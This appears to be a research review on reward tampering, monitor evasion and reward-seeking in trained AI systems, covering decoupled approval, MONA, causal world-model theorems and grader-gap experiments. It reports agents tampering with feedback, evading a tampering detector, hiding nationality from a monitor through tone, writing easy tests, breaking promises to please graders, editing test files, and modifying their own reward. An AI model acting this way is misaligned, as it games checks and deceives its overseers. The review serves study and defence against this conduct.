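Another design treats feedback as evidence of what the user wants, so an agent that falsifies it only becomes worse informed. Such an agent can plan for corrections, but it might also interrogate the user forcefully to learn more. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a case where such an agent is drawn to a state in which all the evidence falsely indicates a high reward. That case is more contrived than the one needed to mislead an ordinary agent, so this design may be less vulnerable.

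Using today's reward function doesn't prevent input tampering, because four fake diamonds taped to the camera lens still count as four diamonds. Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's proposal to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera's picture. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to the lens knows it is fake, so a better world model makes this trick less rewarding. But the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain by adopting beliefs that the function misinterprets.

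### Asking about an action chosen independently

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with an agent that maximises a supervisor's approval one step at a time. The supervisor scores how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent could still tamper, because an action can change the score recorded for it. Decoupled approval addresses this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

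Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the score recorded in that step. If the agent asks the supervisor about the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing. Suppose it instead asks about a separately drawn action, and each draw is equally likely to be working or pressing. The button then adds 10 in half of all steps, whichever action the agent asks about. The recorded score therefore averages 6 when the agent asks about working and 5 when it asks about pressing. The difference is 1, as it would be without the button, so training makes the agent more likely to work. In the diagram, the action taken still influences the recorded score, but no arrow runs from the question to the button.

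The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study tampering. Agents collected apples, and the world stored their feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could pick up and move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
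| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level expected from accidents, since even the agent with a secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from maximising approval one step at a time. Even without decoupling, agents trained this way moved the blocks only when they came across them while collecting apples.

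The detector stopped 98% of episodes by a previously unseen ordinary agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

This early test used small agents and assumed accurate approval, which came from a network already trained on the true rewards. The method's proof also assumes that tampering raises the score for every question equally. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the question is about pressing it. With even odds, questions about pressing then return 5 on average and questions about working return 1, so training strengthens pressing. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that they would violate the assumption in many real settings. For example, if the heating assistant persuades the manager that estimated prices are as good as quoted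 ones, it raises the manager's approval of estimating prices in particular.

### Holding a protected variable at its baseline

A recommender system does better if its users have predictable tastes, but its designers may not want to decide which tastes users should have. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their method scores an action as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under a harmless baseline, while the other variables respond to the action as usual.

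Suppose a recommender shows a user one article on each of two days and earns a point for each click. The user clicks on gardening articles 60% of the time and on angry political articles 50% of the time. Reading a political article on the first day changes the user's opinions, which raises the chance that they click on another one on the second day to 90%. The baseline is to show a gardening article, which doesn't change the user's opinions.

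| Plan | Ordinary score | Score with opinions held at the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening on both days | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Politics on both days | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The ordinary system shows political articles, while the path-specific one shows gardening articles. The path-specific objective removes the arrow from recommendations to opinions but keeps the arrow from opinions to clicks, so the system can still respond to opinions that change for other reasons. If a friend had already raised the user's interest in political articles to 90%, the system would recommend those articles.

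Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. Pushing the person into a river and taking the short path earns a reward of 10, while taking the long path earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person, and the path-specific agent takes the long path. If the person has already fallen into the river, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

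In the sense of intention used here, the path-specific agent doesn't intend to change the protected variable, but it may change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Their method slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change. The method is therefore safe only for variables the researchers call "stable", which are unlikely to be harmed unintentionally. They acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove.

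Farquhar and colleagues show that current-reward-function optimisation and decoupled approval are special cases of their method, with the reward process as the protected variable. In each case, the designers must name that variable in advance and predict how it would behave under the baseline. The method does not reduce a system's incentive to influence its score through a variable the designers didn't name.

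Sometimes the desired and undesired paths share a variable. In the heating example, an accurate report and a misleading one both raise the score by changing the manager's judgment, so holding that judgment fixed would also remove the incentive to do accurate work. The company could instead hold the visibility of failures fixed by scoring a polished report as if all its failures showed. The planner would then work carefully. But someone would have to find the hidden failures to calculate that score, and the original problem was that the manager couldn't find them.

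### Rewarding each step by a supervisor's foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes many paths at once without naming the variables on them. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". A myopic agent considers only its immediate reward. Under MONA, that reward includes a supervisor's prediction of how useful each step will be later, but does not depend on what actually happens later.

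Suppose the heating assistant first proposes a checklist for judging its report, then writes the report. The manager gives a thorough checklist 0.8 and an easy one 0.7. The report will later score 0.6 against the thorough checklist and 0.95 against the easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores from both steps, so the easy checklist gets the higher total, 1.65 to 1.4. MONA compares only the scores for the checklists, so the thorough one comes out ahead, 0.8 to 0.7. The manager doesn't need to realise that an easy checklist would make the report look better than it is.

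The diagram for MONA has no arrow from later states or rewards to the utility of the current step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, in two tasks with two steps each. In a programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the problem. The researchers ran the training ten times with each method. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but overly simple tests, then poor code that passed them. MONA used the same rewards for each step, and its models received less total reward but did better on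 thorough tests that the researchers had kept back.

In the other task, the model decided on invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision using only the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both methods reduced these penalties to less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still scored higher than they could have without nationality.

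The models trained without MONA had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the text. One rewrite described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances doubtfully. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these models performed much worse, while the MONA models performed the same. The MONA models achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality. This is good evidence that MONA can prevent an exploit that a monitor misses, though the exploit needed only two steps.

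The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the decision-maker act on the rewritten application and used its result as the approval, the model again learned to encode nationality in the tone, because this restored the path from the rewrite, through the decision, to the reward.

MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An assistant whose report is graded as a whole could also invent a supplier's price in one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are often easier to detect, and advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. That advice becomes harder to follow as single actions come to include long pieces of work.

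### What the remedies cost

These methods all give up some reward that an unrestricted agent could earn. This is desirable when the reward comes from an exploit, but the agent can also miss good strategies that its supervisor doesn't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The MONA researchers say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with their method, because no supervisor would have approved it in advance. In 2025 they considered MONA probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

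Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about several ways to stop agents from interfering with their reward, including myopia, imitation, quantilisation and risk aversion. Each can weaken the incentive to tamper, but each has a drawback or is incomplete.

A myopic agent has no reason to give up immediate reward to experiment on the reward camera, but it also has no reason of its own to plan ahead. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that reinforcement learning is the method designed for pursuing long-term goals without just imitating a person. Under MONA, the supervisor has to judge whether each step will help in the long run, and the agent can still gain reward by making a bad step look promising.

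An imitator copies what people do, so it shouldn't tamper if they wouldn't. In REALab, an imitating agent collected apples and ignored the blocks. However, an imitator may be limited to what its demonstrators can do, and it may misunderstand them. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an imitator that sees a person buying paperclips, infers that people tend to acquire paperclips, and starts converting the universe into paperclips.

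A quantilising agent chooses at random from the best-scoring share of its options instead of always taking the best. Suppose it has 1,000 plans, and only the ten with the highest scores involve tampering. If it chooses from the top 10%, it has a one in ten chance of tampering. If the designers want better results and restrict the choice to the top 1%, it is certain to tamper. The risk also grows with repetition, since twenty independent choices from the top 10% give an 88% chance of tampering at least once.

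Risk aversion can mean caution about what the agent doesn't understand, as in Cohen's design with a human mentor. It can also mean valuing each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training systems to have this second kind, so that they would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Such a system, if misaligned, might accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that could fail. But risk aversion deters tampering only when tampering is the riskier option. If honest work succeeds 80% of the time and a safe way to edit the score succeeds every time, a risk-averse reward-maximiser has even more reason to edit the score than a risk-neutral one.

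### When the trained system does not follow the objective

The proofs about these remedies assume that the system will pursue its objective as written. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training need not produce such a system. If the heating assistant has learned to want its reports accepted, changing how a planner should evaluate future rewards doesn't remove that desire.

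*Reward Function Design* explains that in actor-critic systems, the critic usually judges complex plans, and its learned estimate can differ from the real reward function in unfamiliar situations. Inventive plans are likely to lead to such situations.

The experiments also show that the written objective doesn't fully determine the behaviour. Uesato and colleagues tried their method with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action. Leaving out one mathematical correction raised tampering from 12% to 19% of episodes, although the feedback was the same. In one loan experiment, the MONA researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still left nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone. The researchers think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before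 this training, so it rarely tried the behaviour that would have earned more reward.

MONA depends less on this assumption than current-reward-function optimisation does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return that reinforces writing the tests includes the code's later score. MONA leaves that score out, so a habit of writing easy tests gets no extra reinforcement when the code passes them, whether or not the model wants reward. Current-reward-function optimisation specifies how an agent should evaluate its plans, so it helps only if the trained system evaluates them that way.

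Even so, a system can acquire goals from sources other than the rewards MONA controls. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model whose developers have given it a "character" might pursue exploits that its reinforcement learning did not encourage. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that training might produce a deceptive agent, although myopia should discourage deception that sacrifices reward now for reward later. Developers also train the same weights on many kinds of task. If they used MONA for reports and ordinary reinforcement learning for programming, the assistant could learn to set itself easy tests in programming, and then do the same with the manager's checklist.

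## Must a capable system model the causes of its own feedback?

Removing a causal path from the objective matters most if the system would otherwise find it. The argument's second premise is that a capable system will find such paths because it models how its feedback arises. Several theorems seem to support this premise. They prove that an agent must learn how its environment works to do well in enough different situations, but not that what it learns must include the grader.

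### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study agents that keep their regret low when their environment changes. Regret is the utility an agent loses by not acting in the best possible way:

regret = E[U | best policy] − E[U | the agent's policy]

When the manager catches one hidden failure in five, polished work earns 0.9 on average and careful work earns 0.8, so an assistant that works carefully has a regret of 0.1. A domain shift is a change to the environment that leaves the goal unchanged, such as a new group of managers. Richens and Everitt consider shifts that fix a variable at one value or change its values by a set rule, and random mixtures of these.

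"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent knows which distributional shift has occurred and keeps its regret low under every shift considered, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact, apart from a few finely tuned exceptions. As regret grows, the reconstruction gets less accurate and can miss weak causal links.

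Suppose managers accept a report only if it uses the format they want, either a table or a chart, and their department influences that preference. Finance managers want a table 80% of the time, and engineering managers 30% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know these figures can tell the assistant how the company will choose the assistant's manager, then see which format the assistant picks.

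The researcher first says that the manager will come from finance, and the assistant picks a table. The researcher then offers a mixture. With probability q the manager comes from finance, and otherwise the manager is certain to want a chart. A table now succeeds with probability 0.8q, and a chart with probability

0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

These are equal when q is 0.625, so an optimal assistant picks a chart when q is lower and a table when q is higher. Once the researcher has found this switching point, they can calculate the unknown figure as 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. The same procedure gives 0.3 for engineering. Changing the department changes what the manager wants, so the department must be one of the causes. The full proof handles longer chains by starting with the variables closest to the utility and working back to their causes.

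The theorem relies on a strong assumption, that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment without practice after the change. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment, and who must assess them well without experimenting. They expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model.

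### The limit to "unmediated" tasks

The proof also covers only "unmediated" tasks, in which the agent's decision does not influence any other variable that affects its utility. A doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has, and choosing a table doesn't change which format the manager wanted. Inventing a price falls outside the proof because it changes what the manager believes, and that belief affects the score.

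The restriction to unmediated tasks excludes the cases that matter most here, because in those tasks the agent has no instrumental control incentives, meaning it gains nothing by influencing its environment. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to other tasks, because they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents robust to distribution shifts learn a causal model of their environment even when their decisions affect that environment. An earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes a method for recovering the model from the agent's choices. The method requires that the agent act optimally under every mixture of shifts and that the researcher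 already know the direct effects of the agent's decision. In the heating example, the researcher would need to know how polishing a report changes the visibility of its failures. The researcher could then infer from the assistant's choices how visibility affects the manager's judgment.

The method can treat a second decision-maker as one more variable, as long as that person follows a fixed policy. This includes a manager who always reads reports in the same way, but it includes one who gets stricter after catching an invented price only if the diagram also contains the manager's memory of it. In the worst case, the resources the method needs grow exponentially with the number of variables, so nobody could use it to examine a large language model.

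### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* reaches a similar conclusion by varying the agent's goals instead of its environment. Its result also covers the case Richens and Everitt left out, in which the agent's actions can change the state of the world.

Its proof relies on either-or goals. For example, an assistant might have to submit 50 polished reports after committing itself to one of two outcomes: the manager will accept at most k of them, or the manager will accept more than k. If the manager accepts 90% of polished reports, a competent assistant will change its answer when k is around 45. Its answers for different values of k therefore reveal the acceptance rate. The error in a probability recovered this way is at most

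√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability, n is the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent.

If an agent performs optimally on sequences of up to 51 sub-goals, its model's error in the probability of an event with a 50% chance is at most 0.1. For an event with a 2% chance, the limit is 0.028, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent therefore need not have learned that such an event can happen at all, so its model could omit a manager's habit of auditing one report in fifty.

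The paper also proves that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model. This exception may apply to a language model that writes one response and receives one score. If the whole response counts as a single action, the theorem doesn't imply that the model must know what determines its score. An assistant that works through a long task in many steps is closer to the agents the theorem covers.

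The 2025 proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, but an assistant cannot see its manager's opinion. Two later papers relax this assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result and also shows that less general agents contain enough information to compute a model of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random and do well only on average.

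Suppose two conversations end with the same message but involve different managers, and the better report for one manager is clearly the worse report for the other. One of Nayebi's results on memory implies that an assistant that does well with both must have some internal state that distinguishes the conversations. The pressure to distinguish them is much weaker when one choice is only slightly better than the other. If one of two bets wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that always chooses the worse bet wins 75% less often than it could have. If the chances are 52% and 48%, it wins only about 8% less often.

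### Good performance with a patchy model

Real networks don't meet the conditions of these theorems, so researchers have to examine the networks themselves to find out how coherent their world models are. In one well-known example, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it learned an internal representation of the board. As Richens and Everitt describe, when researchers edited that representation, the network changed its predictions to fit the new position, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

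This is strong evidence that learning to predict can produce a representation that the network uses. But a representation of the current board is not a full world model in the theorems' sense, which must also predict the results of each action. Zhu notes that the meaning of "world model" is still "surprisingly ambiguous". Othello also has a few fixed rules and no hidden information, unlike the process by which a manager forms an opinion.

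Other systems predict well without modelling the process behind what they predict. AlphaFold accurately predicts the shapes proteins fold into, but Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) concluded that such programs were not learning the physics of folding. This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorems, because a program that only predicts final shapes doesn't have to cope with changes to the folding process. Language models do well on tests of causal reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether they reason causally or repeat causal statements from their training text.

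*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested more directly whether explicit causal structure improves prediction, by comparing models with and without a causal graph of their environment. Both kinds made similar errors in unfamiliar conditions when they could observe everything, but when they could observe only part of the environment, the correct graph limited the spread of errors. A grader's judgment is at best partly observable, so a system without the right causal structure may predict it poorly in new situations.

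However, the argument may require only an incomplete model. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) points out that people often act on causal models that are incomplete and approximate but still useful. The planner in the polished-work example only has to know whether the manager catches fewer than four in ten hidden failures. It can be wrong about why the manager misses the others, and about most of the rest of the company. Gaps in a system's world model are therefore weak grounds for reassurance, although they may lead it to try exploits that fail and alert its developers.

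### Whether the model includes the grader

Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers only the variables that influence the utility, and the researcher chooses which utility to use. The manager's judgment affects the score but not the accuracy of the report. If the utility is accuracy, an assistant could therefore have zero regret without modelling the manager. If the utility is the score, and an assistant's scores stayed close to the best possible however the company changed its graders, its choices would have to encode how those graders judge, whether or not it wanted a high score.

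A good score alone is much weaker evidence. In the polished-work example, careful work always earns 0.8 and polished work can earn at most 1, so an assistant that always works carefully never has a regret above 0.2, even if it knows nothing about its managers. To keep its regret at or below 0.05 with every manager, it would have to distinguish lenient managers from strict ones, choosing polish when the manager catches fewer than 30% of hidden failures and careful work when the manager catches more than 50%.

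If every manager caught more than 40%, careful work would always be the better choice, and the assistant could have zero regret without distinguishing between managers. Better grading therefore reduces both the pressure to model the grader and the reward for exploiting its mistakes. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Even when training tests those distinctions, the assistant might learn a separate rule for each department without representing managers as people who read and judge reports.

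Pre-training text also gives language models some information about graders. An assistant can learn from this text that busy managers rarely check references, but not how often this manager checks them.

Records of graded work can also mislead. In Lange and Kording's example, the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Struggling students would not improve their grades by working less, because aptitude explains both the short hours and the high grades. Similarly, reports with many references might score well because careful authors tend to include them. More records of the same kind would not show whether the references themselves impress managers.

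Reinforcement learning can help show whether references raise the score, because the assistant varies its own reports and receives a score for each. If otherwise similar reports score higher with more references, the references are probably the cause. But the assistant can't tell from the score whether the manager read them, counted them or merely noticed a longer document. It would have to infer that from its general knowledge or other evidence, such as the manager's comments.

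A modest form of the second premise is therefore plausible for language models. They have learned from their training text that graders exist and what kinds of mistakes graders make. The theorems don't show that language models have a detailed model of their own feedback chain, or that they use one when they act.

### Evidence that a system plans with its feedback chain

An assistant that correctly answers questions about its grading might not use that knowledge when it writes reports. Similarly, *General agents contain world models* proves only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

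Researchers could test whether the assistant uses its beliefs about its grader by changing those beliefs. An assistant planning for the grade should adapt at once if told that an engineer will rerun every calculation. But an assistant that wants to help might do the same, because it takes the news as a hint about what the company needs. In a better test, researchers would tell the assistant that the client will rely on the appendix but the grader will never see it. If the assistant then put less effort into the appendix than when it expected the grader to read it, that would suggest it was planning for the grade.

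Evidence from inside the network could support this interpretation. Researchers might train a simple classifier to read the grader's expected verdict from the network's internal activity. A successful classifier would not be enough, because it might be computing the verdict from other information in the network. Researchers would also have to edit the representation and see what changed, as in the Othello experiment. If making the network predict that the manager would believe an invented price led the assistant to invent one, that prediction would be influencing its choice.

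A harder test would require the assistant to combine facts about grading that training had never rewarded it for combining. Suppose it learns from one document that engineers rerun the sums only when a report includes a spreadsheet, and from another that an engineer will grade its next report. It then finds an error in its figures that it cannot fix. Suppose it normally includes a spreadsheet but leaves it out this time, and still includes one when an automatic checker will find the error either way. Habit would be a poor explanation, because no grader had ever reinforced leaving the spreadsheet out. The assistant would have made that choice by using what it had learned about how the evidence it supplies affects the judgment it receives.

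## Do trained models act on beliefs about what is graded?

In July 2026, the AI safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that changed models' beliefs about their grader and measured how this affected their behaviour. The paper defines a model as more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. In the paper, a grader is anything that judges the model, including a test after training or a monitor in deployment.

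### Why telling the model is not enough

The simplest experiment is to put the grader's preference in the prompt. In one such test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved near the end of training) reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

However, capable models often recognise such prompts as tests. Højmark and colleagues show one model deciding to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. In such cases, a reward-seeker gives the same answer as a model that cares about users.

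The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that took some false claim for granted, then trained the model under study to predict the text. In one document, OpenAI's leadership tells a company meeting that double quotation marks in code are "a commitment". In another, European regulators require a particular kind of loop in aviation software. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never how AI models respond, because a model might copy the models it read about.

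### The grader gap

An early version of the experiment failed because each document covered only one party. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that wanted to please users could adopt a grader's favourite style because it assumed users liked it too.

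The final design sets the grader against another party. Suppose researchers make two copies of the heating assistant. One copy trains on documents in which graders reward tables and users prefer charts, and the other trains on documents with those preferences swapped. The grader gap is

gap = R(graders want tables, users want charts) − R(graders want charts, users want tables)

where R is the share of reports that use a table. If the first copy uses tables in 70% of its reports and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. An assistant that followed users would have a negative gap. An assistant that simply liked tables might use them 90% of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero.

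In the real experiment, the models wrote Python code and the preferences concerned three style choices: single or double quotation marks, two ways of building a list, and two ways of handling errors. Højmark and colleagues chose these because neither option is better, so a model has little reason of its own to switch. The documents covered the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, with about 4,600 documents for each combination of party and preference.

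The researchers usually state the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with log(R/(1 − R)) before subtracting. This makes changes comparable when some habits start near 0% or 100% and have little room to move. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 89% to 99% multiplies them by about 12.

### Four checkpoints of one training run

OpenAI supplied four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these placed the code inside an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the code's style.

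Averaged over all the tasks, the grader's lead over users, the leadership and EU law grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000 in all three cases. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.98).

The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. On a set of ordinary programming exercises, the probability of growth was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on which party the grader was compared with. On a task involving moral dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. The researchers don't know why the tasks differed. They suggest that some tasks may give models less reason to think about grading, or may remind them of the invented documents less often.

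### Honesty that depends on the grader

Following a grader's preference about quotation marks does little harm, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. In one set of documents, OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, but the company's grader rewards finishing the task no matter what. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

The copies then faced a coding task they could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access, they had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The reversed documents let us separate three things that might guide a model.

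| What guides the model | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Its own commitment to honesty | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| The leadership's wishes | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| The grader's wishes | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |
| **Early checkpoint, observed** | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
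| **Late checkpoint, observed** | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

The late checkpoint closely fits the row for the grader's wishes. Its gap is 78 points, or about 4.2 in log-odds, compared with 16 points and 0.7 for the early checkpoint. In one response the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It also reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped there. It then made the promise and used the tool.

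The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any invented documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded completion. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior a great deal. A natural reading is that the checkpoint already assumed the grader rewarded completion, which is a sensible belief for a model that had been rewarded in training for passing tests.

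The same copies faced a second test, in which a model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Again the documents had only a slight effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour and a large effect on the late checkpoint's. The first result is therefore less likely to have come from a quirk of the promise task, though both tests resemble situations described in the documents.

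### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what an o3 checkpoint is trying to achieve, so the researchers also tested their method on models whose aims they had set. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. For the version trained to please graders, graders scored 81 points higher than users on one of the three styles.

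On the other three kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders and the training to please users had worked least well. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that a model that leans slightly towards the grader may still have been trained to please users, so changes in the gap are more reliable evidence than its absolute size.

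A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Redwood rewarded them when their code passed unit tests but didn't supervise how they got it to pass, and both learned to edit the test files. The figures below are average gaps in the grader's favour for one style choice, between two ways of building a list.

| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
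|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mention editing tests. Learning only to edit tests should not make a model respond more to a grader's preferences about lists, so the rise suggests that training to cheat taught something more general. Before seeing these figures, Redwood had also noticed that the training had a stronger effect on the gpt-oss model, which reasoned more openly about reward.

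### Which rival explanations survive

The contrast rules out the explanation that undermined the early version, which was that the model adopts the grader's style to serve users because it thinks they share the grader's taste. The model has just learned that users prefer the opposite. It is also unlikely that later checkpoints obey any authority they read about, because the gaps between the other parties would then have grown as much.

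The gap might grow because later checkpoints remember the documents better. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled them about equally well, but the late checkpoint brought them up more often while working. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that had recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. This check is limited because, on the ten tasks with ethical conflicts, it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses. The gap also grew among responses of similar length, so longer reasoning does not explain the growth.

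Documents about graders might also have become more believable than documents about users or executives as training went on. Months of being graded could make it seem more plausible to a model that graders check quotation marks than that a chief executive does. When the researchers asked checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every party and did not particularly favour the grader. They regard this as weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not reflect how deeply the training changed its beliefs.

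Alternatively, a model that is better at programming may associate coding style more with graders than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by making the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but have not run that experiment. The honesty results are evidence against this explanation, since keeping a promise has little to do with coding style.

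The contrast could also come from a model that sees the grader as its developer's real instructions. OpenAI builds the graders, so a model might reasonably trust them over an executive's odd remarks about loops. A reader of the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* made a similar point about how unusual the leadership's preferences were. The broken promises are harder to excuse this way, because the leadership's demand for honesty is neither odd nor trivial.

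The same reader thought that good safety training might lead models to put developers' wishes first, but noted that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader despite its safety training. A lack of safety training therefore cannot fully explain such a lean. The o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The experiment also compares only the parties the researchers chose, so it may have missed something that influenced the checkpoints more than the grader did, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

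The method may not work on future models. One of the researchers wrote in the same forum discussion that more capable models might realize the documents are invented, and that even today's models could probably learn to spot false facts planted by training. A gap of zero is already hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't come to believe the documents.

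### Is the grade wanted for itself?

A model may follow the grader because it values approval itself, or because approval protects another of its goals. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not separate these motives. Both kinds of model would break the promise when they thought the grader rewarded completion. They would behave differently once graders lost their power over the model, but the experiment never creates that situation.

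The difference matters for later training. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions by members of the same team, the strongest reason to expect a reward-seeker to resist alignment training applies to a model that pleases its overseers now so it can do something else later.

Apollo Research has since reported on a language model thinking about the effects of its own training, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). Training has these effects by changing the model's weights, which is the last link in the feedback chain. A model that chose its actions to produce these effects would be treating its score as a means of shaping later behaviour.

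Tampering with its reward would be the clearest sign that a model was pursuing reward for its own sake. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tested for this. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, ending with a chance to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

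Turner reads the result as evidence that trained systems don't care about the reward signal itself. Højmark and colleagues cite the same experiment to support the opposite worry, that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process. At the observed rate, a million trials would produce about 240 cases, which is a lot for a behaviour this serious. But eight cases are poor evidence of a settled desire for reward, and results from a 2024 model are weak evidence of how later models behave.

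The two experiments are compatible, because the o3 checkpoints could follow the grader without touching a stored score.

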